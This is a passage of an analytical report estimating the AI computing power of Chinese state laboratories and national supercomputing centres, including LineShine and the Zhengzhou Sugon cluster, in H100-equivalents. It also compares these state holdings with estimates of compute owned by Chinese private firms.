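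BAAI later worked with the AI institute of the state-owned company China Telecom to train a model with 52 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which took 6.2 × 10^23 operations. *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024) reports that the run used 896 Nvidia A800s and took about two months. The A800 is a version of the A100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, and the whole cluster equalled only about 280 H100s. The reported duration is plausible, since finishing in 60 days would take 43% utilisation at the A800's peak of 312 teraflops. This makes the run one of the best-documented of any Chinese state laboratory.

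BAAI's largest documented training run was probably for Emu3.5, a 2025 model that works with both images and text. BAAI trained the model's roughly 34 billion parameters on more than 10 trillion tokens, mostly from videos and their transcripts. That implies at least 2.0 × 10^24 operations, a little less than PaLM used three years earlier.

| Laboratory | Model | Active parameters, billions | Tokens, trillions | Operations (calculated) | Owner of the hardware |
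|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng Cheng | PengCheng Mind 200B | 200 | uncertain | 4.8 × 10^24 if 4 trillion tokens | the laboratory |
| Shanghai AI | InternLM | 104 | 1.6 | 1.0 × 10^24 | unclear, possibly SenseTime |
| Shanghai AI | Intern-S1, added training | 28 | 5 | 8.4 × 10^23 | unclear |
| BAAI | Tele-FLM | 52 | 2 | 6.2 × 10^23 | unclear, possibly China Telecom |
| BAAI | Emu3.5 | 34 | over 10 | over 2.0 × 10^24 | unclear |

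None of these runs needed a very large machine. About 660 H100s could complete 2.0 × 10^24 operations in three months at 40% utilisation, and a laboratory can rent that many from a cloud company. The runs therefore set a lower limit on the computing power that Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI could use, but not on what either owns.

Renting computing power became more attractive to BAAI in March 2025, when the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List. The listing imposed a licence requirement on chips that BAAI buys. But the rules at the time did not generally treat remote use of a data centre as a transfer of its chips, so BAAI could still run its models on Nvidia hardware that another company owned. The listing gives BAAI a reason to switch to Chinese chips when it buys its own machines, and makes it less likely that the machines it owns in future will account for all the computing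 power it uses.

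## 2026: LineShine in Shenzhen and the 100,000-card cluster in Zhengzhou

While the state laboratories waited for chips or used other owners' machines, two systems outside the laboratories added far more AI computing power. LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, has about 11,100 H100-equivalents and became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2026, based on its measured speed in a public ranking. The cluster at the core node of the National Supercomputing Internet in Zhengzhou reached 100,000 accelerator cards in July. It probably has 47,000 to 49,000 H100-equivalents, an estimate based on the number and likely type of its cards.

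### LineShine's processors

LineShine (灵晟) does all its calculation on the LX2, a Chinese general-purpose processor with matrix circuits in every core, and has no GPUs or other accelerator cards. Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026) credits the design to a team under Lu Yutong, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University who directs the national centres in both Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

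Hardware development began in 2023, according to Dongarra. By August 2025, researchers were using a 256-node pilot system with the same processor to simulate flames like those in rocket engines, as *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) describes. The centre unveiled the full machine in April 2026.

Each node has two LX2s, and each LX2 has 304 Arm cores on two pieces of silicon. Each core has a vector unit and a matrix unit for heavy arithmetic. The vector unit multiplies two rows of eight FP64 numbers (512 bits per row) pair by pair. The matrix unit multiplies every number in one row by every number in the other, an operation called an outer product, and adds the 64 products to an 8 × 8 table that stays inside the core. A large matrix multiplication consists of many outer products. Because the core uses each number eight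 times after loading it once, it spends less time waiting for memory.

The processor's rated speed matches one such step per cycle. At 1.55 billion cycles a second, and counting each multiplication and addition separately, the peak is

$$304 \times 1.55 \times 10^9 \times 128 \approx 60.3 \text{ teraflops (FP64)}$$

According to *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a paper on simulating charged particles, the matrix unit has about four times the FP64 peak of the vector unit. A program that never uses the matrix unit can therefore reach only about a quarter of LineShine's advertised speed. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026) describes a particle-physics program that did not yet use the matrix units.

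Most other supercomputers of this size pair ordinary processors with GPUs, so a program has to divide its work between two kinds of chip and often copy data between their memories. Lu's team calls its design "Online Acceleration". The design removes the bottleneck between the two chips, according to *重磅登顶全球 TOP500！学会副理事长卢宇彤教授领衔“灵晟”超算刷新世界算力纪录* (2026), an article from 广东省高性能计算学会, a provincial computing society of which Lu is vice-chair. This helps programs that switch constantly between matrix multiplication and less regular work. But the 304 general-purpose cores take up silicon that an AI chip would use for more multipliers.

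### Memory and network

The LX2 still has to move data between a small, fast memory and a large, slow one. The fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), holds 32 gigabytes and delivers about 4 terabytes a second. It is divided into eight 4-gigabyte blocks, one for each group of 38 cores, and cores can reach only their own group's block at full speed. The slow memory is 256 gigabytes of ordinary DDR. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) gives its speed as 120 gigabytes a second for each half of the processor, so the HBM is about 17 times as fast. Software for large AI models has to fetch the next layer from DDR while the cores work on the current one, and the LX2 has a separate copying engine for this.

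Dongarra gives each processor 32 gigabytes of HBM and 256 of DDR in one passage of his report, and 64 and roughly 500 in another. The larger numbers almost certainly describe a node, which has two processors. *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a brain simulator for LineShine, lists the smaller amounts per processor and the larger ones per node, and only this reading fits Dongarra's total of about 13 petabytes. His core count of 13,698,720 also looks like a mistake, since 22,680 nodes with 608 cores each make 13,789,440, the number in the TOP500.

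The LINPACK run is another check on the total. Its matrix had 37,647,359 rows and the same number of columns, and took up 11.3 petabytes at 8 bytes per number. On the node reading, LineShine has 11.6 petabytes of DDR, so the matrix would nearly fill it.

A network called LingQi connects LineShine's nodes at 1.6 terabits a second each. Relative to their speed at 16-bit arithmetic, the nodes have about eight times as much bandwidth as the GPUs in large H100 clusters, which commonly get 400 gigabits a second each. Between the two halves of the machine, the network carries at least 3.5 petabits a second, only about a fifth of what all the nodes in one half could send. A training program would therefore do better to keep most of its traffic among neighbouring nodes.

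### First place in the TOP500

LineShine entered the TOP500 in first place on 23 June 2026, with 2.198 exaflops in FP64. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its theoretical peak as 2.736 exaflops, so it reached about 80% of its peak. The previous leader, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, reached 1.809 exaflops. LineShine also came first in HPCG, at 22.0 petaflops. HPCG's calculations are less regular than those in the main TOP500 test and depend more on memory. LineShine's HPCG result is under 1% of its peak, and El Capitan's share is similarly low.

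Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026) notes that the machine's 2 exaflops had been an unverified claim before the TOP500 run. The run is also modest evidence that the machine is reliable. Solving the benchmark's system of equations takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, so at the measured speed the whole machine worked on one problem for about four and a half hours.

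In November LineShine kept first place on the TOP500 list with the same score. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), China had 18 systems on the list, which ranked it seventh among countries and regions, and the United States had 163. The list is a poor guide to how many large machines China has, because most Chinese owners still don't submit theirs. TOP500 (2026) reported only 27 new systems worldwide, a record low.

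LineShine drew 42.2 megawatts during the LINPACK run. At 690 watts each, its 45,360 processors account for about 31 megawatts, and the rest presumably goes to memory, networking and other equipment. El Capitan used 29.7 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), so LineShine used 42% more power to run 22% faster.

LineShine is part of the Shenzhen centre's holdings. Its TOP500 entry lists the national centre as the site and the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center as the manufacturer. The national centre has long used the second name too, so the builder and the operator are probably closely connected.

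### What LineShine offers for AI

The LX2 doubles its speed each time the numbers become half as long, up to FP16. Each node therefore reaches 482.4 teraflops at 16 bits, and the whole machine reaches

$$22{,}680 \times 482.4 \text{ teraflops} \approx 10.9 \text{ exaflops}$$

Dongarra rounds this to 11 exaflops, which equals about 11,100 H100s at 989 teraflops each in FP16. In FP64, LineShine's peak equals that of about 40,800 H100s, because an H100 is fifteen times as fast in FP16 as in FP64 and an LX2 only four times. The new Sunway's processor has the same fourfold ratio, with 13.8 teraflops in FP64 and 55.3 in FP16, so LineShine continues the design of the earlier exascale machines in this respect.

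Under Epoch AI's 8-bit rule, LineShine would equal 20,300 to 22,000 H100s. The lower end uses Dongarra's total of 40.2 × 10^18 INT8 operations a second. The upper end uses his figure per node, 1,920 trillion (four times the FP16 speed), which comes to 43.5 × 10^18 across 22,680 nodes. Few developers train large models in INT8, so 11,100 H100s is the better guide to training.

LineShine also has a measured low-precision result, which most Chinese AI machines lack. HPL-MxP is a version of LINPACK that does most of its arithmetic at low precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. LineShine reached 7.92 exaflops on it, or 72% of its FP16 peak, and came fourth behind El Capitan (16.7), Aurora (11.6) and Frontier (11.4). This was 3.6 times its speed on ordinary LINPACK, while El Capitan ran 9.2 times as fast. TOP500 attributes LineShine's small gain to its lack of low-precision accelerators.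 Its chip's FP16 peak is only four times its FP64 peak, so a much larger gain was hardly possible.

LineShine uses a lot of electricity for a training machine. It draws 42.2 megawatts, or about 3.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), which describes a German university's machine, lists an H100's rated power as 700 watts. Even if servers, networking and cooling double that, LineShine would still use 2.7 times as much power for the same peak performance. An organisation that mainly wanted to train language models would probably not choose this design if it could buy enough accelerators.

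#### A training test with a scientific model

The best evidence that LineShine has been used to train AI is *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their mixture-of-experts model predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them, so chemists can simulate materials without solving the quantum equations each time. The largest version has 11.5 billion parameters, of which 2.9 billion are active.

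On 20,480 nodes the training reached 1.2 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, 24% of the machine's peak in that format. Start-up, including about 24 minutes of preparing the network and loading software, reduced the average over 1,000 training steps to 1.03 exaflops. This training is harder in some ways than training a language model, because it needs 32-bit numbers for accuracy and requires second derivatives, since the forces it trains on are themselves derivatives of the energy. A language model might therefore reach a higher share of LineShine's peak, but this test doesn't show how much higher.

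PyTorch, the standard AI framework, can overlap calculation and communication on a GPU but not in the same way on a CPU, so Zhou and colleagues reserved five cores in every group of 38 for communication and one for the operating system, leaving 32 for calculation. They also wrote routines to move data between the two memories. Together, their changes made each training step of the largest model run five times as fast.

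Like *BaGuaLu* on the new Sunway, this was mainly a test of speed. The researchers finished training only their smallest model, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Lu co-wrote the paper, so the result does not come from an independent user.

### The scientific work

Most of LineShine's known uses are scientific, and many combine simulation with AI. Dongarra counts 14 submissions connected with the Gordon Bell prizes. Three became finalists for the main prize and three for the climate prize.

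One of these programs simulates the Earth on a grid of about one kilometre. AI models replace some of the most demanding physical calculations, reducing the computation needed by 62%. The combined atmosphere, ocean, land and ice model simulates about one year per day of running time. A drug-discovery program searched 10 trillion compounds in 22.6 hours, using AI to choose promising candidates and physical simulation to check some of them. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) uses the machine for quantum simulations of materials, and another group simulated magnetic structures with 1.34 trillion atoms.

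Peak speed can be a poor guide to performance on some of this work, such as the brain simulation in *CerebroSim*. The simulation has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, the scale of a human brain. It ran at 24.4 petaflops on 18,432 nodes, about 1% of those nodes' FP64 peak. Neurons send signals irregularly to many others, so the program's speed depends mostly on memory and communication, and faster multipliers would hardly help.

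*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (Reuters, 2026) cites experts who said LineShine's first place may reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than China's position in AI. The machine's design supports this view. LineShine is excellent for simulation and for AI models within scientific programs, but its peak 16-bit performance is only slightly higher than that of the part of Cloud Brain III that began trial operation in October.

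### The Zhengzhou cluster grows to 100,000 cards

The Zhengzhou machine is much closer to an AI cluster. Sugon, a computer maker that the US Commerce Department put on its Entity List in 2019, built it. Trial operation started in early February 2026 with 30,000 cards and grew to 60,000 in mid-April, as Chik reported in *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in 2 months*. On 10 July Sugon announced the complete 100,000-card system as the Sugon 8000, or Dengfeng, which English-language state media also call the Dawning 8000.

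In April Sugon presented the cluster as a tool for "AI for science". *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (Ma, 2026) lists drug discovery, new materials and clean energy among the cluster's intended fields. By July Sugon was also advertising it for training large language models and running them for customers.

#### The card inside

The card is most likely Hygon's BW1000. *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend for Fourier-Bessel Particle-in-Cell Simulations on CPU/DCU Heterogeneous Clusters* (2026), a plasma-physics paper whose experiments ran on the Sugon 8000, says the system has BW1000 accelerators with 64 gigabytes of memory each. Hygon, which the 2019 press reports spelled Higon, once formed ventures with AMD. Its accelerators still run software compatible with AMD's tools, which resemble Nvidia's CUDA closely enough that moving a CUDA program to Hygon's cards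 is fairly easy compared with rewriting it for Huawei's Ascend.

Sugon and Hygon are separate listed companies with close ties. According to a disclosure in 中国证券报 (2026), Sugon's stake in Hygon had a book value of about 7.03 billion yuan at the end of 2025, and Hygon supplies both the processors and the accelerators for Sugon's servers. 东吴证券's *超节点系列报告二* (2026), a brokerage report, describes Hygon accelerators as the computing core of Sugon's large systems. Chik, however, attributes the Zhengzhou cards to Sugon. This is probably a difference in branding, since *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) calls one older model both a Sugon and a Hygon card.

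The plasma paper gives no speed for the BW1000, but Zhou and colleagues give figures for an unnamed accelerator that is probably the same chip. Besides LineShine, they used a machine they call the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), whose location they don't give. It has 5,632 nodes of eight accelerators each. Each accelerator has 64 gigabytes of memory and peak speeds of 32.7 teraflops in FP64 and 470 in FP16.

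Several details support a fairly strong inference that CNIS is the Zhengzhou cluster. Its accelerator has 320 small calculating units, and the lattice-gauge paper lists 80 compute units for the BW1000. These numbers agree if each compute unit contains four of the smaller ones, as in AMD's designs. CNIS also has a Chinese network similar to InfiniBand, the type Sugon developed. It had 45,056 accelerators when the paper appeared in April, between Zhengzhou's 30,000 in February and 60,000 in April. *TokaGLINT* (2026), a fusion-simulation paper, gives the same accelerator specifications for what it calls "China's latest heterogeneous supercomputer".

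#### How large it is

Another estimate starts from a smaller Sugon system. In December 2025 Sugon showed a cluster of 10,240 cards with a total of "over 5 EFLOPS", according to Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* (2025). If Zhengzhou has equally fast cards, its total is

$$\frac{5 \text{ exaflops}}{10{,}240} \times 100{,}000 \approx 49 \text{ exaflops}$$

which equals about 49,400 H100s if the announcement meant FP16. Neither Pandaily nor 李 (2025), in *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统*, gives a number format or a card model.

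The CNIS specifications suggest that the advertised figure is for FP16. At 470 teraflops a card, 10,240 cards have 4.8 exaflops, slightly below the advertised figure. Sugon may have rounded generously or used a slightly faster version of the card. The same cards would have only 0.33 exaflops in FP64, and 9.6 × 10^18 operations a second in INT8 if their speed doubles at 8 bits.

| Assumption about the Zhengzhou cards | FP16 per card, teraflops | Total FP16, exaflops | H100-equivalents |
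|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed as the December system, announced in FP16 | 488 | 48.8 | 49,400 |
| Same accelerator as CNIS | 470 | 47.0 | 47,500 |
| Same speed as the December system, announced in an 8-bit format at twice the FP16 rate | 244 | 24.4 | 24,700 |
| Older Hygon K100 AI | 192–196 | 19.2–19.6 | 19,400–19,800 |

All the totals are calculations. The first two rows use different evidence and differ by only 4%, so 47,000 to 49,000 H100-equivalents is the most plausible range. The table includes the K100 AI row because Sugon sells systems for several makes and models of card. That row would apply only if most of the cluster had older cards than those the plasma paper describes.

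On the same specifications, the cluster would have an FP64 peak of 3.27 exaflops, higher than LineShine's 2.74. No Sugon system appears in the top ten of the TOP500, although 20% of that peak would have been enough for a place in November. Sugon most likely did not submit the cluster. LineShine is therefore China's largest scientific computer with a public result, but it may not be the largest in the country.

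For comparison, the two largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks had 2.1 million H100-equivalents between them in November 2026, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

### One machine for FP64 and INT8

Computing centres that serve both scientists and AI developers often buy separate hardware for each group, and one set sits idle when its users have little work. In *探访国家超算互联网核心节点* (杨, 2026), Li Bin, a senior vice-president of Sugon, says that the Sugon 8000 has no such partitions and supports every number format from FP64 to INT8 across the whole system. A climate model could run in FP64 and pass its results to a neural network running in FP16 on the same cards.

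The Hygon card that the Zhengzhou cluster probably uses suits both simulation and AI. It has about half an H100's peak speed in both FP64 and FP16, so its FP16 peak is 14 times its FP64 peak, compared with four times for LineShine's LX2. A buyer therefore gives up much less AI speed to get simulation ability than with LineShine. The card's design also resembles the Western GPUs that simulation centres and AI companies have both used for years, which probably makes it easier to attract users.

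Sugon says the system contains six kinds of Chinese chip. The company has not listed all six in its announcements, but they probably include the Hygon processors, the accelerators, and the chips in the network cards and switches.

The network, scaleFabric, carries 400 gigabits a second per link and uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer write directly into another's memory without interrupting its processor. This saves time when thousands of cards exchange results after every training step. Sugon, the manufacturer, says that the end-to-end delay is 0.9 microseconds, that one network can connect more than 110,000 cards, and that it costs 30% less than traditional InfiniBand, the foreign technology it replaces. A short delay between two cards does not guarantee good performance when 100,000 of them communicate at once.

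The chips sit in cooling tanks filled with a clear liquid that does not conduct electricity and boils at a low temperature. The vapour carries heat away, condenses, and returns to the tank as liquid. According to Sugon, the centre's power usage effectiveness is 1.04, meaning that cooling and other overheads add only 4% to the electricity the computers use. Li also argues that a steady temperature makes the parts more reliable, which would matter a great deal with this many of them.

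Yang Lin, an analyst at Guotai Haitong Securities, told 杨 that in clusters of 100,000 cards, the network, liquid cooling, power supply and cabinets now cost more than the GPUs. If this holds for Zhengzhou, an estimate based only on card prices would miss more than half of the cost.

### Who owns and runs the Zhengzhou cluster

It is clear who built the cluster, but neither Ma nor 杨 says who owns the cards or who paid for them. Ma writes that the national network was built under the science ministry's guidance, and 超算互联网联合体 adds the industry ministry, but this doesn't mean that either ministry paid for the machines. The consortium wants the network to have a business model that pays for its further development, so the money could come from a mixture of public funds, company investment and sales.

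Sugon appears to operate the cluster, or to have a large part in operating it, as well as selling the hardware. It announces each expansion, arranges work with AI companies, and discusses how the whole machine might divide its time between training and inference (running finished models). If Sugon also owns the cards, they belong to a listed company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences rather than to a ministry or a public research centre. The owner could equally be a local state investor, as with the computing centre in Zhengzhou's High-tech Zone.

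A count of state holdings can reasonably include the Zhengzhou cluster under the National Supercomputing Internet, whose core node it serves, as long as the count marks the owner as unknown. Without that note, the count would overstate the evidence that the Chinese state controls the cluster directly. Omitting the cluster would remove the largest machine on the list.

The older national supercomputing centre in Zhengzhou, where Zhengzhou University does the buying, is a separate and much smaller holding. Its planned capacity is 100 petaflops, and if that figure is for FP64, the new cluster probably has about 33 times as much FP64 capacity. The older centre may well sell capacity through the same platform, but that would not make the 100,000 cards part of its holding.

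### The platform's 250,000 cards

In April 2026 the National Supercomputing Internet gave access to more than 3 million processor cores and 200,000 GPUs, according to Ma. By July it gave access to more than 3.5 million cores and 250,000 GPUs. The Zhengzhou cluster grew by 40,000 cards over the same period, so it could account for most of the added GPUs.

The platform's total almost certainly includes the core node, because Ma gives the April total for the cluster and the rest of the network "together". If so, Zhengzhou supplied about 30% of the connected cards in April and 40% in July. The other 150,000 cards in July belonged to the centres and companies that had joined the network.

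Their combined AI speed is very uncertain, because the term "GPU card" covers chips of very different speeds. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) lists 24.5 teraflops in FP16 for Hygon's K100 and 192 for its K100-AI. If the other 150,000 cards were all K100s, they would equal about 3,700 H100s, and if they were all K100-AIs, about 29,000. Neither case is realistic, but the eightfold difference shows why the number of cards is a poor guide to training capacity.

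Users reach this hardware through the platform's website, SCNet, which works much like a commercial cloud. It offers AI computing, simulation clusters, storage and ready-made software. It also rents out bare-metal servers, whole physical machines that the customer doesn't share. A university can use the platform for a small simulation and an AI company for a large training run, so the number of connected cards does not show how many are used for AI.

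### Training and inference so far

Sugon has been unusually open about the cluster's limits. Li told Yang in July that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards. He said engineering problems remained, and that even a developer who got all 100,000 cards would struggle to improve its model's performance. Sugon wants to work with model developers on algorithms that make better use of the machine.

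In tests on CNIS, Zhou and colleagues first kept the amount of data in each training step fixed and increased the number of accelerators eightfold, to 45,056. Training became only a little over four times as fast. Each accelerator had less to calculate but still had to exchange results with the others, so communication took a larger share of the time.

They got a much better result by increasing the number of examples per step in proportion to the size of the machine. The paper reports 94% efficiency, although its speeds of 152 petaflops on one-eighth of the machine and 1,048 petaflops on all of it imply 86%. The model usually learns less from each example when steps are larger, but in the researchers' test, going from 512 to 4,096 examples per step raised the final error in energy by less than 10%. A developer with 100,000 cards still has to weigh idle hardware against less efficient learning,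 unless a different way of dividing the model avoids both.

If CNIS is the Zhengzhou cluster, at least one scientific model has trained on 45,056 of its cards at once. Li's statement can still be correct, because the run lasted 1,000 steps and the model had 11.5 billion parameters. The run reached 1.05 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, or 36% of peak, compared with 24% on LineShine. Including start-up, it averaged 26% of peak.

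Commercial training has been on a smaller scale. According to Li, leading Chinese AI companies have completed the pre-training of new language, semantic and "world" models at the ten-thousand-card level. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large dataset, and a world model learns to predict how a physical scene will change. Ten thousand of these cards equal about 4,800 H100s. Li did not name the companies or models or say how long the runs lasted, so outsiders can't check how demanding the training was. Completed pre-training would still be better evidence of usefulness than a peak figure.

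Inference is easier to spread over many cards because separate groups can answer different users without constant communication. The cluster offers more than 400 models online. Li said that if it ran only inference, it would be China's largest "token factory" and could handle 5–10% of the country's current demand. That is a supplier's estimate of capacity, and the actual share must be lower while part of the cluster is used for training and simulations.

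Sugon has begun work on a second all-Chinese cluster of 100,000 cards, for both simulation and AI, and has signed a strategic agreement with the AI for Science Institute in Beijing (北京科学智能研究院) to develop and build it. 杨's report in July gave no site, budget or opening date. With cards like those in Zhengzhou, the cluster would add 47,000 to 49,000 H100-equivalents, but it counts as planned capacity until Sugon installs them.

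## How state holdings compare with private firms' fleets

By late 2026 the known machines of China's state laboratories and national centres had about 76,000 to 78,000 H100-equivalents. More than 60% of that is in the Zhengzhou cluster, whose owner is unknown. Chinese companies owned roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the state bodies have a small share of the country's AI computing power, though a much larger one than a year earlier.

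### Adding up the state machines

| System | Date | Status | 16-bit peak, exaflops | H100-equivalents | Confidence in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight, Wuxi | 2016 | working | 0.13 | 127 | low |
| Cloud Brain I, Shenzhen | 2019 | presumably working | 0.10–0.12 | 101–121 | low |
| Cloud Brain II, Shenzhen | 2020 | working | 1.05 | 1,060 | high |
| New Sunway | 2021 | presumably working | 5.95 | 6,000 | medium |
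| LineShine, Shenzhen | 2026 | working | 10.9 | 11,100 | high |
| Zhengzhou core-node cluster | July 2026 | working | 47–49 | 47,500–49,400 | medium |
| Cloud Brain III, first part | October 2026 | partial, in trial operation | 10 | 10,100 | medium |
| **Total in operation** | | | **75–77** | **76,000–78,000** | |
| Cloud Brain III, remainder | no date | planned | 6 | 6,100 | medium |
| Second Sugon cluster | no date | planned | 47–49 | 47,500–49,400 | low |
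| **Total planned** | | | **53–55** | **54,000–55,000** | |

High confidence here means the chip type, chip count and number format are public and agree. Medium means at least one of these is an inference or an outside estimate. If the owners have retired TaihuLight and both older Cloud Brain machines, the total falls by less than 2%.

The number format matters much more. If the figures behind Cloud Brain III and the Zhengzhou cluster are both 8-bit, the machines in operation have only about 48,000 H100-equivalents. Ownership matters even more, because without the Zhengzhou cluster the total is about 28,500.

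Some machines are missing because their 16-bit speed is unknown, including the new-generation Tianhe in Tianjin, Tianhe Xingyi in Guangzhou, Zhejiang Lab's clusters and anything that the Shanghai and Beijing AI laboratories own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al.) gives chip counts that suggest what else might exist. It lists 64,000 Shensuan-1 chips, Hygon's first accelerator, with 0.2% of the performance in its worldwide dataset, or roughly 2,000 H100-equivalents. It also lists 160,000 MT-3000 chips, which NUDT designed and the new Tianhe probably uses, with 0.0% of the performance. That figure could reflect missing 16-bit data as easily as slow chips.

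To avoid double counting, the table also omits the other 150,000 cards on the National Supercomputing Internet.

### Epoch AI's estimate for China

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. These figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million.

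Separate estimates for each chip maker give a similar result. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a median of 400,000 H100-equivalents for official Nvidia sales to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses Epoch AI's data for these chips, gives about 700,000 for Huawei and 22,000 for AMD. The total is 1.12 million, or 5.6% of 20 million.

The state machines' combined total for late 2026 is 7–8% of one million. This percentage mixes two conversion rules, because Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds. Under Epoch AI's rule, the state total would be about 82,000 to 89,000, mostly because LineShine's figure would nearly double. This change is small compared with the other uncertainties.

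A more serious problem is that the million excludes most of the state machines. Epoch AI counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips for China, while LineShine, both Sunway machines and very probably the Zhengzhou cluster use other makers' chips. Cloud Brain II has Huawei chips, but they date from 2020 and Epoch AI's ownership data start in 2022. Cloud Brain III's chips would be in the estimate only if Huawei delivered them before 2026. The state machines therefore have to be added to the denominator as well, which lowers their share to about 7%.

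The million also includes chips that were not yet in operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases most of its figures on chip makers' revenue, which the makers record when they deliver chips to a server assembler. Installation can come months later. The state table counts only machines in operation, so the comparison slightly favours the companies.

### Smuggled, rented and other Chinese chips

ChinaTalk tried to count every chip Chinese users could access, including the categories that Epoch AI's 5% figure leaves out. It estimated the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

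| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range | In Epoch AI's 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | yes |
| Huawei | 700,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 for all Chinese makers | yes |
| Other Chinese chip makers | 204,000 | included in the row above | no |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | no |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | no |

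The smuggling estimate is sensitive to new evidence. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI now counts smuggled chips separately, at 300,000 to 1.6 million for 2024 and 2025. China may therefore have received more Nvidia computing power illegally than legally. Neither estimate identifies the final buyers, so some of these chips could be in state laboratories.

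Rented chips belong to cloud companies such as Oracle, whose cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, is the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate. Excluding rented chips, ChinaTalk's total for China is about 1.8 million chips, and the state machines equal about 4% of that. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on rented chips, because of the delay in sending data abroad. The delay would be a problem for a training run split between China and Malaysia, but a developer can also put the whole run in one foreign data centre.

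Nick Corvino's companion article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, works backwards from the computation that Chinese models need and reaches nearly the same 2.8 million. The match depends on Corvino's assumption that 20% of China's installed chips are working at any moment, within a plausible range of 10–30%. The same demand would imply 5.6 million H100-equivalents at 10% and about 1.9 million at 30%.

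#### A conflict over Hygon

ChinaTalk credits Hygon with 160,000 chips, equivalent to 26,560 H100s. The Zhengzhou cluster alone probably has 100,000 Hygon cards with nearly twice that computing power. ChinaTalk's figures average 0.17 H100s per chip, close to Hygon's older K100 AI. The BW1000, which researchers describe at Zhengzhou, probably reaches about 0.48. The most likely explanation is that ChinaTalk counted mostly older cards, sold before the cluster was complete.

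Shipment data show that Hygon could have supplied Zhengzhou's 100,000 cards, though that would be a large order for the company. According to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, the research firm IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese-made cards shipped in China in 2025. Huawei, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon account for about 1.31 million of these, which leaves some 340,000 for Hygon and all the smaller makers.

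### What the private companies own

No large Chinese technology company has a fleet figure as firm as LineShine's. Most public estimates count chips bought or sold, often without specifying the chip model, and the computing power of a given number of chips can differ several-fold depending on the model.

| Company | Published figure | Date | H100-equivalents (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 310,000 Nvidia Hopper chips | end of 2024 | 46,000–145,000 |
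| Tencent | 230,000 Nvidia Hopper chips | bought in 2024 | 34,000 if all are H20s |
| Alibaba | one site with H20s, plus 470,000 T-Head chips sold | 2026 | 32,000 for the site, up to 102,000 with all T-Head chips |
| Baidu | 200,000 Kunlunxin chips sold | about early 2026 | up to 26,000, plus unknown Nvidia chips |
| Huawei's cloud | 1.25 million Ascends made for all customers | about early 2026 | unknown part of 700,000 |

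The ByteDance and Tencent figures are public claims that Pilz and colleagues collected but could not verify. "Hopper" is Nvidia's name for a generation of chips that includes the H100 and the much slower H20. If all of ByteDance's chips were H20s, each with 15% of an H100's performance, they were equivalent to 46,000 H100s. The upper figure assumes, not very realistically, that ByteDance bought all of the roughly 116,000 H800s (the version of the H100 made for China) that Nvidia legally sold in the country.

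The purchase dates allow a better guess. According to Pilz and colleagues, ByteDance bought about 50,000 of the chips in 2023, when the H800 was still legal, and 240,000 in 2024, when the H20 had replaced it. If the 2023 chips were H800s and the 2024 chips were H20s, they add up to about 86,000 H100-equivalents. ByteDance alone would then have had slightly more AI computing power at the end of 2024 than all the state machines in the table combined had two years later.

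ByteDance has since bought many more chips. It spent 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2025 and planned to spend 100 billion yuan in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The article does not specify which chips ByteDance bought in 2025 or where they are. If it spent the $12 billion on H20s, at an assumed $12,000 each, they would equal about 150,000 H100s. If it instead bought B200s for data centres abroad, at $35,000 each, they would equal about 850,000 H100s. The 2026 plan depended on Nvidia's faster H200 and on Beijing's approval, and Epoch AI found that H200 shipments to China had not begun by January 2026.

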